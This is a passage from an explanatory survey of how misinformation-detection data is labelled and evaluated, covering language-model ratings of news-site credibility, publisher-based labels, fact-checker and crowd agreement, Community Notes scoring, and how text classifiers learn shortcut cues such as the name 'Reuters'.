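Language models could in principle rate the sites that the lists miss. Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. On the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the models' rankings correlated at 0.79 with one another on average, but only at 0.50 with the merged expert scores. Larger models more often returned −1, mostly for less popular sites, and smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets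 in Bangladesh*, report the same pattern of refusals and invented answers for that country's 20 most popular outlets. So the models help least with the obscure and non-Western sites that the lists miss.

Later results look better. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) tested three models on 47 American and German outlets and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with MBFC's credibility ratings. Two of the three models were newer than any that Yang and Menczer tested, but the study also averaged many answers per outlet and used far fewer outlets, chosen partly because people had already rated them. Two of the three models also sometimes named MBFC or similar organisations when explaining their ratings, so the expert ratings were probably in their training data, which would produce high correlations even if the models couldn't assess a news site.

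*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and compared their reliability ratings with NewsGuard's. The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but two models classified about a third of the reliable sites as unreliable. When the models received only the web address, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for one of Google's Gemini models and from 0.79 to 0.77 for an OpenAI model. Both models therefore kept most of their performance without seeing the homepage text.

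A language model that rates publishers is a poor check on existing lists of publisher ratings, since it may be repeating them, although this is not a fault if its job is only to report reputations. The same problem can arise when a language model labels single articles. If it can see the publisher's name, it may be labelling the publisher again. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found credibility expectations for particular news brands inside models that process both images and text, and discusses how someone could exploit a trusted brand to launder content. One precaution is to hide the publisher's name. Another is to make the model apply explicit criteria, as *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) does with prompts based on professional fact-checkers' methods, although it too rates whole outlets.

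The models' errors also vary with an outlet's politics. Loru and colleagues found that the models misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centre or left-leaning ones. They attribute this to associations in the training data, such as extremist language appearing alongside misinformation, rather than to a partisan preference. Yang and Menczer found a liberal bias in every model's default ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings may simply be close to the experts' ratings. MBFC's credibility ratings of American outlets correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in those outlets, but did not correlate significantly with Republicans' trust. If so, switching from a language model to the original list would not remove the partisan disagreement.

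### An invented example and a real one

Suppose the list is right about every publisher. A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 articles from unreliable publishers, 40% of which are misleading, and 1,000 from reliable publishers, 5% of which are misleading. A classifier learns to tell the two groups of publishers apart perfectly and flags every article from the unreliable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
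|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Not misleading | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If the test labels each article by its publisher's reputation, the classifier is 100% accurate. If people label each article instead, the same predictions are correct for 1,350 of the 2,000 articles, or 67.5%. By the human labels, 400 of the 1,000 articles it flags are misleading, a precision of 40%, and it identifies 400 of the 450 misleading articles, a recall of 89%.

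A classifier that judged every article correctly would score only 67.5% on the publisher-label test, because it would pass the 600 sound articles from unreliable publishers and flag the 50 misleading ones from reliable publishers. The developer would reject it and keep the one that recognises publishers. Training on these labels also favours recognising publishers. If the wrong labels were scattered at random, a model could largely average them out, since nothing in the text would predict them. Here the publisher determines every label, including the wrong ones, and articles contain many clues to the publisher, such as bylines, stock phrases and house style.

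The 89% recall counts each article once, although readers see some articles far more often than others. If 98% of views go to the reliable publishers, and the 5% and 40% rates also hold for views, then misleading articles from reliable publishers make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of views, and those from unreliable publishers 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%. The classifier would flag 0.8 of 5.7, or about 14% of misleading views. Its accuracy over all views would be 93.9%, slightly worse than the 94.3% for a program that never flags anything. These results depend heavily on the 5% rate. If only 0.5% of views of reliable publishers were misleading, the classifier would flag 62% of misleading views.

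For real articles, the mismatch can be larger than in the example. In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Mergerson and colleagues had two journalism doctoral students label the credibility of 706 articles on US politics from the first ten days of February 2018, using fact-checks, primary documents and coverage in reputable outlets. The team counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or if it contained at least one major misleading claim or a misleading headline, so 169 of the 190 "fake" articles were mixtures of true and false.

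Publisher labels based on NewsGuard matched the article labels 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when 44 articles from CNN and NPR were left out. Including them raises the rate to 54%. Of the 368 articles from "fake" publishers, 118 (32%) were fake. Bipartisan Report, which the list marked as fake, had 12 fake articles out of 76, a smaller share than the 32 out of 79 from NewsBusters, which the list marked as real. Even for Infowars, the students rated 30 of 43 articles mostly true.

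The 51% shouldn't be taken as a general figure. The team sampled equally from four groups (reliable left, unreliable left, reliable right and unreliable right) and later dropped articles without a political slant. This left many articles from partisan outlets and few from large general newspapers, where publisher labels would presumably do better. The category was also difficult to judge, and the two students' agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

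Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on their article labels. It reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 87.85% in earlier work that applied the same features and type of model to publisher labels. They compare their result with a baseline of 58.9%, but 516 of the 706 articles were true, so labelling every article true would have scored 73%. This suggests that their features were fairly good at separating publishers but barely useful for judging articles.

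### Uses that suit these labels

Publisher labels remain attractive because they cover more material than any other kind of label. Fact-checkers select what they check, usually popular and clearly verifiable claims, whereas a publisher-labelled collection can contain everything that hundreds of outlets published over several years, including opinion and speculation that can't be rated true or false. The labels are also stable. Bozarth and colleagues saw few sites removed from most lists, and Verhoeven and colleagues report that MBFC seldom changes a rating. Verhoeven's team accepts that the labels are noisy and assumes only that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from a less reliable publisher.

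That assumption is enough for many studies of sharing. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) collected posts on seven social media platforms that linked to rated news sites, mostly from January 2024, and nobody could have read and checked every linked article. Comparisons of sharing can be correct despite a good deal of label noise. Suppose 10% of one community's links and 20% of another's go to unreliable publishers. At the invented rates above, 8.5% of the first community's links and 12% of the second's are misleading. The labels rank the communities correctly, but the second community's share of links to unreliable publishers is twice the first's, while its share of misleading links is only about 40% higher. The ranking would be wrong only if the rates differed enough between the communities, for instance if one of them shared mainly the accurate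 articles from unreliable publishers.

Bozarth and colleagues similarly found that their estimates of the amount of fake news depended on the list. With every combination of lists, though, the share of fake news rose during the general election campaign, and fake news sites gave more of their coverage to Clinton's emails than traditional outlets did. The effect of political scandals on the share of fake news was less robust and changed sign depending on the list. A careful study therefore repeats its analysis with a second list, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) does with NewsGuard and MBFC.

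Publisher ratings can also help decide what people should check first. Lin and colleagues suggest sending more content from popular, low-rated sites to human fact-checkers. With the invented rates, a reviewer would find something misleading in 40% of the articles from unreliable publishers, compared with under 6% of views picked at random. But the ratings would be a poor basis for hiding articles automatically, because 60% of the hidden articles would not be misleading.

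Anyone who trains an article classifier on publisher labels should test it on labels given to individual articles. Checking a random sample of 500 articles by hand is enough to estimate, to within about four or five percentage points, how often the two kinds of label agree.

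## Labelling by fact-checkers and by crowds

Labels for individual articles and claims come mainly from professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary readers. Fact-checkers look up the evidence, but they are few and slow. Large groups of ordinary readers are cheap to recruit, though they usually judge a headline without looking anything up.

### What a fact-checker's verdict means

At PolitiFact, whose verdicts appear in many datasets, reporters look for claims that they can verify, that matter, and that would make an ordinary reader wonder whether they are true. A reporter researches each claim and proposes a rating, and a panel of three editors votes on it. The claim about the Ohio doctor suited this process because it was a single factual statement.

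PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. The last is for claims that are both false and ridiculous. The middle ratings also cover misleading content. "Mostly False", for example, includes statements that contain some truth but leave out facts that would give a different impression.

William Yang Wang's LIAR dataset (2017) contains about 12,800 short statements with their PolitiFact ratings. His best model chose the correct rating out of six 27% of the time, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common rating. The dataset includes some facts about each speaker, but not the evidence that PolitiFact's reporters used to reach their ratings.

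FEVER, which James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, has three labels: Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Info. Annotators wrote about 185,000 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and then judged each claim against Wikipedia. Each label therefore describes how a claim relates to Wikipedia, and a false claim can be correctly labelled Supported if Wikipedia is wrong.

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) covers 75 datasets, each with its own criteria for truth. To compare them, the team merged the labels into true, false, mixed and unknown, which loses some of the distinctions that fact-checkers draw. Eight experts also judged whether the truth of claims sampled from 29 datasets could be determined. A claim such as "The senator said the earth is flat" can't be checked because it doesn't identify the senator. They judged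 that more than a quarter of the claims in the LIAR dataset may be impossible to check even with a web search, while the FEVER dataset passed. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had an F1 score of about 89% on FEVER and between 45% and 51% on LIAR. Some of that gap is due to the claims and labels, not the model's ability to judge truth.

How fact-checkers select claims also affects what a model learns. The true claims in their archives are mostly ones that somebody doubted, so undisputed everyday statements are rare. In one collection that Thibault and colleagues examined, nearly all tweets that mentioned politicians were labelled false. A model trained on it could score well by relying on politicians' names, but on a platform it would flag much ordinary political news.

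### Agreement between fact-checkers

It is hard to measure agreement between fact-checking organisations because they often check different claims. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* compares verdicts from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org. It notes that sometimes only one of them has checked a claim, and recommends that fact-checkers publish estimates of their reliability.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this problem by hiring three experienced freelance fact-checkers to research the same 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring those that were popular or that its systems had flagged as possibly false or misleading. Each checker worked alone and classified the article's central claim as true, misleading, false or not sure. All three gave the same answer for 102 articles, two of the three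 agreed on 87, and all three differed on 18. In a trial round, the team had discussed disagreements with the checkers and concluded that they were reasoned rather than careless.

Two of these checkers picked at random would agree, on average, on 131 of the 207 articles (102 + 87/3), or 63%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so researchers usually report kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa here was 0.38.

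Adjusting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) had two people judge whether a correction written for a post on X also applied to posts on Bluesky, another social network. The two people agreed on 92.8% of 11,900 pairs, but kappa was only 0.57. This is because the correction applied to few of the pairs, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance.

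Allen's checkers also rated each article on seven scales, such as how accurate and how unbiased it was. The correlation between checkers' average ratings was 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. Allen and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of fact-checking organisations, by Michelle Amazeen and Chloe Lim, that found agreement of 0.66 and as low as 0.47.

### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

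Suppose a developer tests a model on the 207 articles and compares its one answer for each article with the verdict of one of the three checkers, chosen at random each time. At best, the model will on average match the checker on all 102 unanimous articles, two thirds of the 87 where two agreed, and one third of the 18 where all three differed. That is 102 + 58 + 6 = 166 articles, or 80%, even if the model has access to every relevant fact.

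A model's expected accuracy on any single item is limited to the share of competent checkers who would choose the most common verdict. If three quarters of them would call a claim false, a model that answers "false" will be right 75% of the time when one checker supplies the test label. A model that scores well above the limit, such as 95% on labels this uncertain, has probably learned one checker's habits or an accidental clue in the dataset.

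Developers can raise the limit by taking the majority verdict of several checkers, since majorities vary less than individuals. Using fewer categories also helps. Merging "misleading" and "false" into one label removes disagreements between the two, but it also removes the information about which articles mislead without being false. Allen and colleagues warn against treating a single fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a model. Datasets such as LIAR do something close to this, since each claim has one organisation's verdict, although several editors voted on it.

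### Uscinski and Butler against fact-checking

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checkers' methods are unsound. Fact-checkers don't select statements systematically, so their tallies can't show how often a politician tells the truth. They may treat a sentence containing several facts as one claim, or split a sentence and rate the parts separately. They also rate causal claims and predictions. Uscinski and Butler think these practices rest on the naive assumption that political facts are unambiguous, so anyone who contradicts them must be lying.

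Amazeen replied in 2015 that critics of fact-checking had generalised from selected examples, and that fact-checkers who examine the same claim tend to reach consistent verdicts. Her comparison of PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, which found a correlation of 0.66, gives the second point some support. But that correlation still leaves many differences in the middle of the scale, and two fact-checkers who agree can both be wrong if they consult the same experts.

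Some of these criticisms matter less than others for someone building a dataset. The lack of systematic selection undermines any count of a politician's lies, but it doesn't make an individual verdict wrong. Developers can leave out predictions, split sentences that contain several facts, and use a separate label for disputed causes. Most of the remaining claims would then be like the one about the Ohio doctor, where the argument that facts are open to interpretation is weak. The labels would be more accurate but would cover fewer of the posts that a platform worries about.

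### Crowds of ordinary readers

Allen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could produce similar labels at much lower cost. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them the headlines and opening sentences of 20 of the 207 articles. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's web address. All participants rated their articles on the same seven scales the fact-checkers used, without doing any research, and took 36 seconds per article on average.

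The team then simulated crowds of different sizes. For a crowd of eight, it drew four Democrats and four Republicans at random from an article's raters, averaged their ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the eight raters had seen the publisher, their average rating correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers, which was not significantly different from the 0.62 correlation between one fact-checker and another. When raters hadn't seen the publisher, it took twelve of them to reach a similar correlation. With 22 raters who had seen it, the correlation was 0.66. At the study's pay rates, ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

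This comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's and so is easier to correlate with. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. By that rough standard, the crowd comes close to matching one professional, which is impressive for half a minute's work per person.

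The crowd did best where the fact-checkers agreed. Allen and colleagues calculated how often a crowd of 26 would rate a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen one that was not true. When raters saw the publisher, the figure was 86% across all articles. Whether or not they saw it, the figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% to 78% for the others.

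Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got less encouraging results with newly published articles. Every day for 39 days, they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality sources: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 Americans and a group of professional fact-checkers evaluated the full text of each article within 72 hours of publication. The study covered 135 articles and collected 12,883 evaluations from ordinary readers.

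The team counted the most common professional verdict as correct. *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), the researchers' account of their work, reports that one professional agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds that took their own most common answer were correct less than 63% of the time, and crowds of only people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professionals on the articles used for that test.

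The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Godel's readers saw whole articles from poor sources, while Allen's saw only headlines and opening sentences from a mixture of good and bad sources. Many of Allen's articles were also months or years old, so the truth about them was well established, and some participants may have remembered it. Godel's task was closer to what a platform faces on the day a story spreads, but Allen's results are better evidence that crowds can label a training set, which does not have to be done quickly.

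Crowd ratings of this kind measure whether people think a post is accurate, not whether it leaves them with a false belief. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked Twitter users whether potentially misleading tweets were accurate and whether they agreed with each tweet's main claim. Among people who saw no correction, the two answers correlated at only 0.45. Seeing a correction made people about 26% less likely to agree with the claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. The researchers suspect that people sometimes call a tweet accurate because it seems to express a larger truth.

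A model trained on such ratings would learn which headlines look plausible to people who haven't checked them. The Chicago Tribune's headline about the "healthy" doctor would probably score well on several of Allen's scales, including whether the event happened. Allen's participants could also choose "misleading" as a category, and a developer interested in headlines like the Tribune's should use that answer instead of the average rating.

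### How Community Notes scores a note

On Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). AI programs can submit notes too, but people rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

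The core of the system is a model that predicts the rating r that user u will give to note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general mean, which reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater intercept, i_u, is how much more generous this rater is than others. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which the model estimates from the ratings alone, without asking anyone about their politics. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. It is a bridging score, which measures agreement between people who usually disagree.

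Suppose a note has a factor of 0.8. The model then adds 0.4 to the rating it predicts from a rater with a factor of 0.5, and subtracts 0.4 for a rater with a factor of −0.5. If only the first kind of rater likes the note, the model attributes most of their high ratings to shared viewpoint. The note intercept becomes large only if the second kind of rater likes it as well.

The model chooses its parameters by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large parameters. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts (0.15) as on factors (0.03), so the model explains ratings through viewpoint as much as it can before attributing them to the note itself. The core model publishes a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), it classifies a note with an intercept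 below −0.05 as "Not Helpful". Most notes fall between the two thresholds and remain "Needs More Ratings".

### The penalty on notes with few ratings

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows how the penalty on intercepts also penalises notes that few people have rated. Take one note with k ratings and hold everything else in the model fixed. Each rating leaves a residual, which is the actual rating minus what the model would predict from the rater's generosity and viewpoint. Without a penalty, the best estimate of the note's intercept would be the mean residual. With the penalty, it is:

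note intercept = mean residual × k / (k + 8.97)

This is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings with a residual of zero to every note. To reach an intercept of 0.40, the mean residual therefore has to be at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k). Notes that raters like less need many more ratings:

| Mean residual | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 9 |

A mean residual of 0.5 is already a good result. A note would get it, for example, if its raters all had an expected rating of 0.5 and all chose "helpful". Eighteen such ratings would give the note an intercept of only 0.33, so it would stay hidden.

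Laprevotte also points out that a favourable rating can lower a note's intercept. A note with 36 ratings and a mean residual of 0.5 has an intercept of just over 0.400, so the system can publish it. If a generous rater, whose expected rating was 0.7, then chooses "helpful", the residual is 0.3. The sum of residuals rises from 18 to 18.3, but the intercept falls to 18.3/45.97, or 0.398, which is below the threshold.

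The penalty keeps the system from publishing notes based on a few lucky or coordinated ratings. But many notes never receive more than a few. Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes that had passed the other main tests and would eventually reach 0.40 if they kept receiving similar ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. X has since added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so publication no longer always depends on this formula.

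### How many notes appear, and how late

Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, counted 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years. X published 8.3% of them, and 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note received a published one. Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 of 857,256 notes, or 10.7%. For notes written from January 2024 to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that X had published 9.4%, while 87.1% still needed more ratings. Meta, which replaced its American fact-checking partners with a similar system in 2025, has published about 6% of its notes.

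Published notes also tend to arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its displayed note, while a post gets half of its reposts within about 6.25 hours. *Fact-check?* (2026) instead measures the delay from when a user first asked Grok, X's chatbot, about the post. Where a note eventually appeared, the median delay was 7.3 hours.

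Most notes remain unpublished, so the absence of a note is weak evidence that a post is accurate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) finds that posts whose claims are harder to check are less likely to receive a helpful note within 24 hours. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the system left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every condition the team tried, even though every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of them. These error rates depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that many helpful notes go unpublished because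 they get too few ratings.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule that compares a note with notes that X has already published. For each side of the viewpoint scale, the rule records four numbers: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. A note qualifies if it is at least as strong as five published notes on all eight numbers, and no rejected note is at least as strong as it on all eight. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and it must still qualify after the rule adds one imaginary opposing rating of maximum strength. The rule compares only the ratings, so the published notes can be about any subject.

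Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 notes in the order contributors wrote them. The rule published 105,019 notes, including 75.4% of those that X had published and 35,945 that it had not. For notes that both the rule and X published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, and their ratings are a useful check on quality. These users rated the rule's additional notes as helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes.

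However, about a third of the additional notes that the rule published early no longer met its standard two weeks after they were written, when X fixes a note's status. If X used the rule alongside its current system, five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the pending notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%, but a single account could suppress only 5.6% of published notes, down from 24.4%. A replay also can't show how publishing a note earlier would change its later ratings.

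### Training a classifier on notes

One clear advantage of Community Notes labels over most fact-checks is that a note can correct a misleading post whose literal claims are true, as Arora and colleagues point out. A note could have told readers of the Tribune headline how many people die in any two weeks. Most English-language notes also include a link, so the label often comes with an explanation and a source. Notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate.

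But the rating applies to the note, and measures whether people with different viewpoints found it helpful. If a developer labels every post with a published note "misleading" and every other post "not misleading", the model will partly learn which posts attract volunteers who can quickly agree. It would probably give low scores to misleading posts on divisive subjects, because notes on those subjects are less likely to win support from both sides. The post with the most notes in Mohammadi's data is Donald Trump's from August 2023, with his police mugshot and the words "Election Interference". X published none of its 90 notes, so this method would label the post "not misleading" whether or not it was.

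Developers would do better to use published notes only as a source of misleading examples, after removing notes that just explain a joke. For examples that are not misleading, they could use posts on which contributors wrote that no note was needed, provided that raters on both sides found that argument helpful. They should leave out posts whose notes still need more ratings.

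## Training on text and finding out what the model has learned

Once the examples have labels, training a simple text classifier takes less than a minute. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, did it on a laptop with ISOT, the collection of news stories on which Nasir and colleagues' classifier had reached 99.5% accuracy. ISOT contains 21,417 articles from Reuters, labelled "real", and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, labelled "fake". The labels are based on the publisher, so a model could do well on ISOT just by recognising Reuters articles.

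### From an article to a score

Verma's program joins each headline to its article, puts everything in lower case, and strips out web addresses, digits and punctuation. It lists the words and the pairs of neighbouring words, drops very common words, and keeps the 50,000 most frequent terms. An average article contains about 190 of them. Each term then gets a value:

value = (1 + ln c) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)))

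Here c is the number of times the term occurs in the article, N is the number of training articles (27,177), and n is the number of those that contain the term. The second factor is 1.7 for a term found in half of the articles and 6.6 for a term found in only 100, so the rare term counts nearly four times as much. The program also rescales each article's values so that long articles don't dominate.

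Let z be the logistic regression's weighted sum of these values, including the constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into the probability that the article is fake. Training searches for the weights w that minimise this loss:

loss = ½ Σ w_j² + C Σ ln(1 + e^(−y_i z_i))

The second sum runs over the training articles, and y is +1 if an article's label is "fake" and −1 if it is "real". An article with z = 3, which means a 95% probability of being fake, adds 0.05 to that sum if its label is "fake" and 3.05 if its label is "real". The first sum keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets the balance between the two.

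### Why any predictive feature lowers the loss

Suppose training starts with every weight at zero, so that every article has a probability of 0.5. Raising the weight of one term by a small amount δ then changes the second sum by about

−(δ/2) × (T_fake − T_real)

where T_fake and T_real are the term's total values over all fake and all real articles. If the term is more common in fake articles, a positive weight lowers the loss, and if it is more common in real ones, a negative weight does. Only a term with equal totals makes no difference at this point. Truth appears nowhere in the calculation except through the labels.

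The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of ISOT's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones, or about 21,250 and 10 articles. Suppose a classifier has one feature for whether the name occurs and another that bears on truth, such as whether an article contains a quotation known to be invented. If that quotation occurred in 500 fake articles and no real ones, the gradient on its weight at the start of training would be about 42 times smaller than the gradient on the weight for "Reuters".

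The imbalance grows during training. Each article's influence on the weight updates is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives the article's correct label. This factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.01 once the model is 99% sure of the correct label. Once an easy cue lets the model classify most articles correctly and with high confidence, little loss remains from which it can learn anything harder.

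Verma adds that no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles. A rule based on facts and a rule based on house style would therefore fit the labels equally well, and more articles of the same kind would not help tell the two rules apart.

### Fine-tuning a language model

A bag of words does not represent the difference between "the vaccine killed him" and "he was killed before the vaccine arrived" well, so a developer might try a model that takes each word's context into account. Verma used DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT with about 66 million weights, which had already learned a good deal about English by predicting missing words. It splits an article into pieces of words, up to 256 in the main experiment, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. Six layers adjust each list according to the surrounding words, and a final layer turns the result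 into a score.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train such a model on the labelled examples. The usual loss has the same form as the second sum above, but all 66 million weights can change. Verma made two passes through the training articles, changing the weights in small steps. DistilBERT reached an F1 score of 0.999 on ISOT, against 0.991 for the best word-counting model, but did worse than that model on topics kept out of training. The larger model had the capacity to represent facts, but it could reduce the loss on ISOT without using them.

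### What is left when the obvious clues are gone

Verma analyzed ISOT with a logistic regression to find out where the high scores come from. Each article in the dataset has a subject field. The real articles have only the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones have six other subjects.

| What the classifier could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field alone, no text | 1.000 |
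| Headlines and articles, uncleaned | 0.994 |
| The same, without "Reuters" and duplicate articles | 0.981 |
| The same, also without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words | 0.926 |
| Headlines only, after cleaning | 0.927 |
| All the cleaned text, but only 543 training articles | 0.933 |

The first row shows that any study that used the subject field as a feature measured nothing about the articles. Duplicates were a subtler problem. In an ordinary test set, 19% of the articles also appeared word for word in the training set. But removing both the duplicates and the name "Reuters" lowered the score by little more than one point.

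The words with the largest remaining weights explain why. "Said", the weekdays and "factbox" counted towards "real", and "video", "featured image" and "getty images" counted towards "fake". The first group reflects a news agency's writing style, and the second reflects websites that embed pictures and clips. These patterns appear throughout the text, so a developer can't remove them by deleting a few giveaway words.

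### Keywords and dates that predict the label

Other datasets share ISOT's problem. Thibault and colleagues tested many datasets by training a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on only the 40 most frequent words in each. Random guessing gives an F1 score of roughly 50%, but the random forest scored 92% on ISOT. The test flagged six of the claim datasets and six of the nine datasets of longer texts.

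One of the flagged collections is TruthSeeker2023, the set of tweets with the politicians' names mentioned earlier. All 2,584 of its examples that mention "Harris" are labeled "false", as are 99.6% of the 10,664 that mention "Biden", while 63% of those that mention "Trump" are labeled "true". In IFND, a set of Indian news items, 98% of the examples containing "viral" and 99.8% of those containing "fact" are labeled "false". The likely reason is that fact-checkers' own wording ended up in the false examples.

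Dates can reveal the label just as well when researchers collect true and false examples at different times. On Twitter16, a set of rumours from Twitter, a model that saw only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which reflect when the user posted it, scored 96%. GPT-4, which read the text but had not been trained on the collection, scored 56%. A higher score on this collection therefore doesn't show that a model is better at judging what a tweet says.

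Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because forty words cannot show a difference in sentence length or tone, and many of the datasets have no dates to examine.

### Proxies across the field

Xiao and Mayer (USENIX Security 2025) looked for such problems across the whole field. They started from 23 survey papers, added the most cited papers in Google Scholar and 29 from security conferences, and ended up with 248 papers published between 2009 and 2024. They examined the methods of 87 in detail.

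About 70% of the papers that report performance claim over 80% accuracy on some task, but very few of the methods check facts. Every article-level method in the review uses a proxy instead, usually the style or topic of the text. About 60% of the claim-level papers also use proxies, such as writing style, the reputation of the source or other users' comments. Of the article-level papers, 42% trained and tested their methods on the same story, such as the Boston Marathon bombing or the 2016 US election. Fewer than 10% of all the methods were tested on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% were tested in real time. Only one article-level paper tested its detector against writers trying to evade it, and accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

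Xiao and Mayer chose highly cited papers, which favours older work, and they leave a full discussion of large language models to others. Their conclusions therefore apply mainly to classifiers trained on labelled collections, and much less to systems that look up evidence.

### Features from accounts, networks and websites

Account-level methods can work without analyzing text, using an account's age, profile picture and biography, and what it posts and comments on. Most are trained on published lists of accounts that investigators have linked to influence campaigns, especially Russian ones. The investigators often had unpublished intelligence, so the classifier can only flag accounts that resemble those on the list. In 2021 Twitter publicly rejected four popular rules of thumb for spotting automated accounts, and several of the reviewed methods relied on similar rules.

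Network-level methods represent users as points and their interactions as lines between them. They look for unusual patterns in how a story spreads or for groups of accounts that act at the same moment. A liar can't evade them by rewording a post. But a story has to spread before it leaves a pattern, so these methods can't catch it early. Coordination also isn't proof of bad intent, since fan clubs and trade unions coordinate their posts too.

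Website-level methods can use the domain name, advertising, visitor demographics, or the hosting company and security certificates. These features also have little to do with wording, but models can learn shortcuts from them too. In one training list, all the real news sites were still active but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so a model could score well by learning which sites had shut down. Two studies tested website classifiers in real time, and both reported large drops in performance, probably because most websites do not carry news.

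### Three replications

Xiao and Mayer also tried to repeat published results. In each group, they started with the most cited paper and worked down until they found one whose code and data they could get. Fewer than 30% of their attempts succeeded. The three studies they found are better documented than most, so their flaws are unlikely to be the worst in the field.

Nasir and colleagues' news classifier was tested on stories from Reuters and The New York Times, half of which had been falsified. Its accuracy was 0.507 for Reuters and 0.492 for The New York Times, about what a model that ignored the edits would get. Such a model would average 0.5 regardless of the share t of stories it called true, because it would be right about a share t of the unedited half and 1 − t of the falsified half. With 100 stories from each source, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the classifier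 may have been slightly sensitive to the facts, but not enough to be useful.

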